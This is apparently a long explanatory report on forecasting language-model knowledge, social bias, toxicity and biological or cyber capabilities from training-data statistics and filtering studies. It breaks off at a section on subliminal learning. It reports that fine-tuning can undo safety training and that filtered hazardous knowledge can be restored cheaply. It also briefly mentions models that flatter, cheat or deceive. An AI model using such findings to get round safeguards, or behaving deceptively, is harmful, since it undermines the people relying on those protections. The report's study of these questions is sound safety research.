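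Outsiders can forecast a model's translation quality fairly well from public data. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), of the translation company RWS, tested more than 50 models on translation into 29 languages. Average quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a public web dataset. Those shares range from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian. They also found that the penalty for rare languages is shrinking with newer models. A developer's own figures would improve the forecast most where its training mix differs from the web's.

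However, models that translated well were often close to chance at spotting grammatical errors in sentences that linguists chose for their difficulty. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What breaks the prediction

A search for "Dante" misses a document that calls him only "the author of the *Divine Comedy*". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the open-data model Pythia-12B was more accurate about people and things mentioned more often in its training data, whether mentions were counted under any name or only under the name used in the question. The count across all names predicted accuracy better. In Calderon's tests, rewording the question made no significant difference, but reversing it lowered recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and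 74% when it asked for the subject instead.

**Synthetic data.** A developer can have a model rewrite one page 50 times, so counting a fact only in the scraped text would miss most of its appearances in the training data. The rewriting model may also add facts that weren't on the page. Udandarao and colleagues found the usual trend in artificial image-caption pairs, which suggests that counts can still predict what a model knows if they include the synthetic data. It remains unclear whether 50 rewrites teach a fact as well as 50 independent pages do.

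If one document says a poet was born in a certain village and another says which province the village is in, a model could work out the poet's home province even if no document mentions the poet and the province together. Kandpal and colleagues' method can't handle such a case, because they discarded questions with a count of zero as probable tagging errors. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning let models built for it answer questions about 5–20% of the facts they apparently hadn't stored.

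When Kandpal's team gave models the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, the models no longer struggled with rare facts. Ordinary search software, which sometimes fetched the wrong paragraphs, also helped most on rare facts. Counts of how often a fact appears in training data are therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant with web search can answer a question, but they still help predict its answers when it doesn't search.

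### Why a list of sources can't replace a count

Suppose a historian wants to know whether two models, each similar to BLOOM, can name the town where diplomats signed a minor treaty. Both developers disclose that they used "web pages, encyclopedias, books and government documents". In one corpus, 10 documents mention both the treaty and the town. In the other, 1,000 do, because that developer kept an archive of diplomatic papers that the other developer filtered out. If accuracy rises evenly with each tenfold increase in documents, then based on BLOOM's results, the first model has about a 25% chance of answering correctly and the second about 45%.

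The disclosures are identical, so the historian can't see this difference in them. Adding each source's share wouldn't help if government documents made up 5% of both corpora. Someone has to search the text itself, which requires access to it and a lot of computing. Kandpal and colleagues took about three weeks to tag 2.1 terabytes on a machine with 128 processor cores.

Counts from an open corpus are easier to get and can often substitute for counts from a model's own training data. The same team compared counts across five English corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is common in one is usually common in the others. The historian could search an open corpus such as C4 to get a reasonable idea of which treaties a closed model is likely to know. This works only to the extent that the developer's data resembles the open corpus, so it would miss the diplomatic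 archive. A disclosure would be most useful if it described the unusual material a developer had added or removed.

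## Predicting social bias from statistics of the training text

Counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence helps predict whether a model will correctly answer where Dante was born. A similar count may help predict social bias. If nurses are usually "she" and engineers are usually "he" in a corpus, a model trained on it will probably use the same pronouns when a user asks for a story about a nurse or an engineer.

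### From word counts to a predicted skew

A corpus association measures how often two kinds of words occur together, such as how often "nurse" appears in a sentence with "she" rather than "he". A bias score measures a tendency in the model's output, such as the share of its stories about nurses in which the nurse is a woman. The forecaster uses the corpus association to estimate the bias score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sentences mentioning engineers in a corpus contain 2,000 female words ("she", "her", "woman") and 8,000 male ones, so 20% of the gendered words are female. The simplest prediction is that the model will match the corpus, and about 20% of the engineers it writes about will be women. To check this, a researcher has the model write 1,000 short texts about an engineer and discards the 400 that contain either no gendered words or both kinds. Of the other 600, 78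 (13%) contain only female words. The prediction got the direction of the skew right but overestimated the share of women by 7 percentage points.

Researchers first studied this link in word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed for each word from the words around it, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed that vectors learned from ordinary text can contain gender biases, as Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) recount in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. For example, the vector for an occupation may be closer to those for male words than to those for female words. But bias scores based on a model's internal numbers may not correlate strongly with its behavior in practical tasks, so many later studies measure its output instead.

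### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues traced gender associations from a corpus to the models trained on it. They used OLMo 7B, an early open-data model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its searchable corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 85%. For most occupations, the share of female words was lower than women's share of US workers in that occupation.

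The researchers then had the pretrained model continue 23 sentence openings for each occupation. Thirteen were neutral, such as "On a typical day, the nurse", five were flattering and five were unflattering. They generated 50 texts per opening at each of four settings for how the software picks tokens. They also tested two post-trained versions, SFT and Instruct. Developers had fine-tuned SFT on example answers, then trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers to make Instruct. The tests produced more than 3 million texts, and the researchers counted only those whose gendered words were all male or all female.

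The pretrained model's output correlated strongly with Dolma across all types of opening and all four settings. On average, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the output than in the corpus. The type of opening and the settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. A forecaster with the Dolma counts could therefore have predicted which occupations the pretrained model would treat as male, and roughly how strongly.

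The table covers four sectors. The corpus shares are calculated from the study's scores for how far each sector was from an even split. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower women's share was in each model's texts than in the corpus.

| Sector | Women's share in Dolma | Pretrained | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | −7 | +21 | +51 |
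| Life and social science | 26% | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14 | −3 | +7 |
| Construction and extraction | 13% | −7 | +5 | +10 |

About 70% of the engineers and architects Instruct wrote about were women, although the Dolma counts alone would have led one to expect mainly male engineers. The construction workers it wrote about were still mostly men. For the post-trained versions, the correlation with Dolma was only moderate to low.

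If a developer published only a summary score, readers could miss this reversal completely. The average distance from an even split across all occupations was 0.25 in both Dolma and Instruct's texts, even though the skew had switched from men to women in most occupations.

Some of the difference may come from the test. The pretrained model continued sentences, while the post-trained versions responded to requests, such as describing a good candidate for a job. The post-training data was also less skewed toward men than Dolma. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, and in the preference data, the rejected answers were more imbalanced than the accepted ones. This might explain a move toward equality, but no one would predict a majority of women from it.

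Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found the same puzzle in OLMo 3. They asked four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model to write stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying the people's gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times the pretrained version's odds after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on rewarded tasks. At that final ratio, if the pretrained version made an engineer a woman in 20% of stories, the last version would do so in about 44%.

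The researchers looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones overall, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Neither figure explains the shift. The researchers again used a different kind of prompt for the pretrained version, which may have contributed to the first jump, but they used the same kind for all the later versions. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women throughout. In this model, a forecaster could have used the stereotype to rank the occupations, but would have badly underestimated how often women appeared in most of them.

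### Political lean

Political opinions are harder to count, because an article can favor a policy without using any particular word. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which they continued training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave each model the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

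Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text, so a source's politics was usually enough to predict the direction of the change, but not its size. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, but most shifts were small. News changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of only 0.64, and longer training on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes.

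Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared whole corpora with the models trained on them: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They used language models to label a sample of documents from each corpus as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. For each policy, the corpus got a score:

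stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing ones, so 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents give a score of 0.5. To measure the models' positions, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools and collected 2,160 answers to each, in many wordings.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors of 1.7 to 6.3. Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data averaged 0.88. Pythia had the lowest correlation, 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

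These high correlations don't show that knowing which corpus a developer used improves a forecast. Each is based on only eight policies. The pretraining corpora also correlated with one another even more closely, at 0.96 on average, so a forecaster could probably have predicted Falcon2's positions almost as well from Pythia's corpus as from Falcon2's own.

Sources can matter more when one political viewpoint dominates the text available in a language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models were more favorable to governments when prompted in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, so they also studied China in detail. They found news scripted by the Chinese state in training datasets, and an open-weight model became more favorable to the government after further training on such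 material. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, but one of them reports in a follow-up on the website solomonmg that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

A developer that discloses only "Chinese web text" doesn't reveal how much of it came from state media. The names of the scraped sites would help, but developers have mostly left them out of their EU summaries. Auditors with access to a corpus could also compare it with the 118 million state-media articles collected in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

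### Why bias tests disagree

Which of two corpora looks better can depend on the test of bias. Ali and colleagues trained 12 versions of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. The versions came in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, and used three training sets: Wikipedia, English web pages from Common Crawl, and both together.

As the models grew, gender stereotypes about occupations became slightly stronger in those trained on Wikipedia and weaker in those trained on web pages. But the web-trained models produced more hostile text when completing sentences about groups such as Muslims and elderly people. Both results fit the training text. Wikipedia linked "professor" more strongly with male pronouns, though differences for many other occupations weren't significant, and the web pages were more negative about nearly all of the roughly 50 identity groups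 tested. A reader told that a model was trained on "moderated, high-quality text" could reasonably expect less hostile output, but not weaker stereotypes.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, whichever corpus they had been trained on. But all the models still flagged too many harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" or "homosexual". The researchers attribute this mainly to the fine-tuning data.

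Two tests can disagree even when both measure gender and occupation. For each occupation, Ali's team calculated:

bias = log(p_she ÷ π_she) − log(p_he ÷ π_he)

Here p is the probability the model gives a pronoun in a sentence such as "___ is a nurse", and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 30%, whatever the occupation. Its score is zero for every job because naming the job doesn't change these probabilities. Thaler's method would instead find about twice as many men as women in every job. Both results are valid, so a prediction that a model will be "biased toward men" is meaningless unless it specifies the test.

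Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the bias in the output, at least for image models. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". No single figure for the share of men among attorneys in the training data could predict both results.

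### When a model seems to exaggerate its data

If women are 25% of the engineers in a model's training images but only 10% of those it generates, the model seems to have made the bias worse. Researchers call this bias amplification. Seshadri's team measured it as:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For the engineers, this gives 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. Across 62 occupations, the researchers first found an average of 12.6 points.

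Much of this came from the choice of training images. The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", didn't mention gender, but about 60% of the captions in the training data did. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected: captions specified it for 68% of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Only 10% of the engineers whose captions didn't mention gender were women, the same percentage as in the generated images.

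When Seshadri and colleagues compared the output only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, average amplification fell to 4.4 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7. The model was reproducing its data quite faithfully, but counting the men and women in every image captioned "engineer" was the wrong way to predict what it would generate from a prompt that didn't mention gender.

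A similar mismatch may explain some of the 8.5-point gap between Dolma and the pretrained OLMo. A phrase like "female engineer" raises women's share in the corpus, but the sentence openings contained no such phrases. Counting words within a sentence is also crude, because "The engineer thanked her" adds a female word to the count for engineers even if the engineer was a man.

### Toxic text and later detoxification

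In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that removing abusive text from a corpus can make the pretrained model less abusive without making the finished model less abusive. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of C4 text and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

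On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the pretrained model scored 41.4 without 4chan posts and 49.5 when they made up 10% of the data. The order reversed when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic:

| Treatment | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
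| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

In steering, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and shift the numbers away from it while the model generates text. Weak steering barely reduced either model's ability to predict ordinary text, so a general loss of ability in one model doesn't explain the large difference in toxicity. For most treatments, the benefit peaked when 4chan posts made up about 10% to 15% of the data, then shrank as their share rose further.

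Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on few examples of toxic text represents toxicity with some of the same internal features as unrelated ideas, so it is hard to suppress toxicity without disturbing those ideas. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. Consistent with this, simple classifiers were slightly better at recognizing toxic text from a model's internal activations when the model had been trained with 4chan posts.

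The Swiss developers of Apertus disclosed that they had removed toxic documents with a classifier. That is good evidence that the pretrained model is less toxic than it would otherwise have been. Li's results suggest that it is much weaker evidence about the assistant, which the filtering could even have made more toxic, depending on how the developers did the post-training. But Li's experiment used small models and two extreme sources, and nobody knows whether the best proportion of toxic data for a leading model would be 10%, 0.1% or zero.

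Post-training may also hide a tendency without removing it. Li and colleagues cite research in which post-training led models to bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text but left the mechanism in place. They also cite findings that further fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of safety training, even unintentionally. Gadhia and colleagues cite similar evidence for social bias, including a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues of how models judge people by their dialect. Statistics about the pretraining corpus may therefore help predict how an open-weight model will behave after somebody else modifies it, even if they predict little about the version its developer released.

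### Which statistics a disclosure would need

To predict the direction of a gender bias in a pretrained model, a forecaster needs the number of male and female words that refer to people in each occupation. The developer should count these in text that resembles likely prompts, and report mentions that specify gender, such as "female engineer", separately. To predict political bias, a forecaster needs the number of documents for and against each policy, in each language. The share of a corpus that comes from Wikipedia, books or web pages isn't enough to predict social bias, because the same source can be less biased on one measure and more biased on another.

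The EU form doesn't cover any of these figures, but a developer could publish them without revealing its data mix. Outsiders can also estimate them from an open corpus. Such estimates should be reasonably accurate for political positions in English, given how similar the corpora in Ceron's study were.

Statistics from the pretraining data aren't enough to predict the size of a bias in a finished assistant. Counts from the post-training data would help, but in OLMo 3 they didn't account for the increase in female characters. The developer would also have to report how much post-training changed the bias score, by giving the pretrained and final models the same prompts. That test would measure the final model's bias directly, so there would be no need to predict it.

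## Inferring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities from the subjects covered in the data

The presence of dangerous subjects in a model's training data is weak evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon, because nearly every large collection of web text includes some virology. Verification that the data doesn't cover those subjects is much better evidence, at least about what the model knows without help.

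### When the subject is in the corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) searched a standard web corpus for about 6,000 technical terms associated with biological threats. Documents containing at least two of the terms made up 8.42% of the corpus, and most were probably harmless. A classifier then checked these documents and, at one setting, rejected only 0.94% of the corpus. A developer could therefore truthfully describe the same corpus as "1% hazardous biology" or "8% hazardous biology", depending on which documents it counted as hazardous.

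A model can also be trained on hazardous material without learning much of it. The researchers trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the whole corpus, and it scored 43% on a test of threat-related biology, where guessing would score 25%. In a similar experiment at Anthropic, a medium-sized model trained on unfiltered data scored 33.7% on questions about weapons. A forecaster who knew that either corpus contained dangerous material would still have needed to know how large and well trained the model was to predict its score.

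### When developers remove it

O'Brien's team trained several more models of the same size from scratch on filtered data to test how leaving a subject out affects a model. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text per model, and midtraining used another 50 billion tokens.

The strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more of the listed terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way. In midtraining, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained to distinguish threat-related papers from general biology, and removed 4.96% of all midtraining documents. Even the most compute-intensive filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

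The WMDP-Bio benchmark has four-option questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and compared the probability it gave to each one.

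| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Since guessing scores 25%, a fair measure of the effect is the share of above-chance performance that the filter removed:

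share removed = 1 − (filtered score − 25) ÷ (unfiltered score − 25)

With the options shown together, this comes to 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. With the options scored separately, the strong filter removed all of it. Someone who knew that the developers had removed this subject could have predicted the direction of the change, but not its size. Knowing the amount removed wouldn't have helped much either, because the filter that deleted more documents did slightly worse on one of the two tests.

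The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Evidence that the training data lacked a subject should therefore remain useful after a company fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.

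Filtering is less useful against someone determined to reverse it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a person who already had suitable data could do so for less than $100 in computing. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the makers of the WMDP datasets and tests spent more than $200,000 on them.

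Filtering gave almost no protection when the prompt supplied the information needed to answer. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the relevant text.

The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a small model that mostly copies the answer, but less reassuring for one that can explain the passage, connect it with others and correct the reader's mistakes.

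Filtering may also remove knowledge more effectively than dispositions. O'Brien's team suggests that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge. This would explain why removing 4chan posts could leave the finished model more toxic in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### What "we filtered the data" leaves open

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The new model scored 30.8% on the weapons questions, compared with 33.7% for the original, which reduced the advantage over guessing by a third. They found no significant drop on tests of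 general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. This is the only filtering experiment described here that covers chemical weapons, but it gives a single score for all four kinds of weapon, so it doesn't show how well the filter worked for chemistry.

One result suggests that a filter's published accuracy may not predict its effect on the trained model. The best classifier on the researchers' test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model following written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Yet when the researchers used the large model to recheck what the small one flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that the test documents, which were written by AI, were too unlike real web pages.

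The unit that a filter removes can matter even more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, while a token filter can hide one medical sentence in an article about farming and leave the rest.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out either medical documents or individual medical tokens, and compared each with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model matched the document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the training compute, and the token-filtered one with less than a seven-thousandth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. Two developers could therefore both truthfully write "we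 removed medical content", even if one had set its model back over 200 times further than the other.

Rathi and Radford were partly following up an earlier observation that GPT-2 had learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. The nominally English corpora that Blevins and Zettlemoyer studied also contained text in other languages, and material on hazardous subjects could be scattered through documents on other topics in the same way. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their filter targets medical knowledge, and that some text containing none may still improve a model's medical ability.

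Several leading developers say they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but as of August 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or with what result. Without those details, a reader can predict little more than that the model knows somewhat less about the filtered subjects than it otherwise would.

A developer can also train on the material and still release a model that lacks the knowledge. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which keeps knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous uses in a separate module that the developer can switch off. It performed as well as data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A developer could therefore use one corpus to produce a version for vetted laboratories and a version with much less of this knowledge for everyone else,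 and the same training-data summary would describe both.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. They have fewer other sources of skill than models trained on text, so the subjects in their data should better predict what they can do. A National Academies report, discussed in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), treats biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities in this field.

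The best-known case is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training data of 9 trillion base pairs. For safety, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

Public descriptions of this exclusion differ. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* refers to pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, which could include bacteria as well as viruses. In an interview published by Stanford University (2025), a developer says they "left out the genomes of viruses". But *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) points out that the released corpus includes viruses that infect bacteria. A reader of the interview would therefore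 wrongly expect Evo 2 to know nothing about any virus.

The exclusion weakened the model where the developers intended. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.034 between the model's scores for mutations in human viruses and laboratory measurements. Modest fine-tuning on the missing kind of data raised the correlation to 0.164, close to the result for a protein model whose developers hadn't excluded such viruses.

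More surprisingly, the researchers got a correlation of 0.159 without fine-tuning Evo 2, by fitting a simple statistical model to its internal activations. Evo 2 had apparently learned something relevant from other organisms. All of these correlations are low, and Wei's team cautions that Evo 2's abilities are still limited and not easy to exploit. Fine-tuning also helped much more with close relatives of the viruses in the new data than with distant ones.

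*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly partial recovery after fine-tuning Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 on a task related to how an unfamiliar virus evades immunity, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.8 for a specialist tool.

Neither team could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on everything. Maiwald's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, made that kind of comparison by training protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. The absence of a subject from the training data is therefore stronger evidence about a large model of this kind than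 about a small one.

The effect also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, a single family accounted for about three-quarters of the decline in predicting viral sequences, and for some families, predictions about mutations barely got worse. A forecaster who knew only that the developer had removed all viral proteins could expect worse results on average, but couldn't say whether the model would be worse at any particular virus. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing.

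The developers of *Protein Set Transformer*, a model trained on viral proteins, argue that it poses little risk partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its data infect humans. The model could still learn about those viruses from related ones, but this figure is better evidence than a statement that the data includes viruses. It also applies only to this model. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces LucaVirus, a model built for virology, so leaving some viral data out of Evo 2 doesn't keep such data out of other biological models.

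### Proposals to control biological data

If public data can reverse an exclusion for less than $100, governments may prefer to control the most dangerous data before developers get it. In Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the proposal is to sort biological data into five levels:

- Level 0 is everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data, and has no restrictions.
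- Level 1 is data from which AI could learn the general makeup of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- Level 2 links viruses to traits that matter for pandemics in animals.
- Level 3 links viruses to traits that make them dangerous to people.
- Level 4 covers variants with more dangerous traits than those found in nature.

Controls become stricter at each level. At the highest levels, researchers would bring their software to a secure computing facility and take away only results that the facility had checked. The plan focuses on new data because data that is already public can't be withdrawn. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* puts the controlled share of data at about 1%. A related paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of such models.

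The levels could also improve disclosure if developers stated the highest level of data in their corpus. A forecaster would learn much more from that than from the phrase "biological data". But this works only if data produces capabilities closely related to the information in it, an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues state openly. They acknowledge that some models predict from sequences how well viruses will function, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels cover. If models generalize well enough from low-level data, the levels will need revision. The information that Wei's team found inside Evo 2 is an early sign that models might generalize this well.

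A memo from EBRC (2026), an American engineering-biology consortium, warns that records posing little risk individually could together reveal characteristics of a pathogen. A corpus made up entirely of low-level datasets might therefore be more hazardous than its label indicates.

Controls could also slow useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the early weeks of an outbreak, when scientists need to share data quickly. Bloomfield's team would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers much of the objection, although officials would first have to recognize the outbreak. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a complementary approach that would restrict access to the riskiest biological AI tools instead of the data.

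### Hacking as a product of general skill

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company limited access to it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's red team said that the company hadn't explicitly trained the model for these abilities and that they had arisen from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

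Outside evaluators agreed that the abilities were real. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, and called it a step up from earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed public evidence and found that the model was much better at exploiting known flaws, but that its practical gain in finding new ones was less clear.

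Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's explanation. A model that was "not explicitly trained" could still have learned from a corpus full of security research, or been rewarded for programming tasks that exercised the same skills. But the explanation is plausible, because a programmer who can find and fix a flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit it.

This makes hacking skill much harder than biology knowledge to predict from the subjects in the data. O'Brien's team could delete less than a tenth of its documents with very little loss of general ability in the model. To prevent hacking skill, a developer might have to remove a lot of the ordinary code that makes the model valuable to most of its customers. None of the filtering experiments described here attempted this. A forecaster would probably learn more from a model's scores on ordinary programming tests than from searching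 its corpus for hacking forums. A developer's promise that it had excluded such forums would be weak evidence that the model couldn't hack.

### Why the inference is weaker for general models

Biological capability could come to resemble hacking in this respect. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues say real biological risk may also depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. A strong general model might combine textbook biology with laboratory technique and troubleshooting skill, all learned from harmless sources. A model that reasons can also sometimes work out a fact it apparently hasn't stored, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

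The net effect on frontier models is unclear, and no developer has published an experiment testing it on a leading model. In the experiments on medical text and viral proteins, filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model in either had only 3 billion parameters. The tests also measured how well models predicted specialist material or answered questions about it, not whether they could use reasoning to make up for missing knowledge.

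Fine-tuning and tools weaken the inference further. A description of the pretraining data can't cover what a customer later adds to an open-weight model or what an assistant finds through web search. The pretraining data is a better guide to a closed model without search, because outsiders can't retrain the model and can supply new knowledge only through the prompt.

The labels in most disclosures are too broad to support inferences about these capabilities. O'Brien's team replaced the documents removed by the weak filter with other flagged documents that the classifier had approved, so the share of scientific text stayed about the same. A developer could accurately report the same percentage of "scientific text" for the filtered and unfiltered corpora, even though the models trained on them differed in their knowledge of biological threats. The categories on the EU form, which mostly describe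 where data came from, have the same weakness.

### Whether detailed disclosure could help attackers

A more detailed description might help people who want to misuse it. If a developer published exactly which documents it had removed, anyone who wanted to restore the dangerous knowledge would know which documents to use. Details of the filter could help someone write material that gets past it. Researchers with no product to protect also act on this concern, so it isn't merely an excuse for secrecy. O'Brien's team released its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out. Black and colleagues left some details out of their published methods and offer their code only on reasonable request.

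Wei and colleagues, by contrast, published more because the data and software they used were already public and they judged that the benefit to safety research outweighed the risk. How much a disclosure helps an attacker therefore depends on what the attacker could already get.

The argument against disclosure is strong for the removed documents and the exact filter, but much weaker for the information a forecaster needs most: the broad subjects the developer removed, their share of the corpus, whether the filter worked on documents or tokens, and how scores changed on hazardous and ordinary tests. O'Brien's team published all of this without releasing the dangerous text. An attacker would learn that the model lacks knowledge of a subject, but could also find that out by asking it a few questions.

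Developers could give the remaining details to regulators in confidence. A regulator could then examine the filter, sample what it removed and publish a short conclusion. Anthropic does something comparable with its risk report for Mythos Preview, where it says it will ask internal and external reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate. Other forecasters would have to rely on the regulator's competence, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that inaccessible datasets leave outsiders uncertain about what a model can do. A published conclusion from a regulator that had seen the data would reduce that uncertainty far more than the words "filtered for safety" from a developer with a commercial interest in the model.

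## Properties of training data that descriptions miss

A regulator could confirm everything a developer says about its filters and still have little idea whether the model will flatter, cheat or deceive. The subjects in a corpus indicate fairly well what a model knows, but much less about how it tends to behave, because training can produce a malicious model from data that nobody would call malicious. Descriptions fail to predict behavior for several reasons, and more detail from developers would fix only some of them.

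### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up traits that the output never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with small open-data models:

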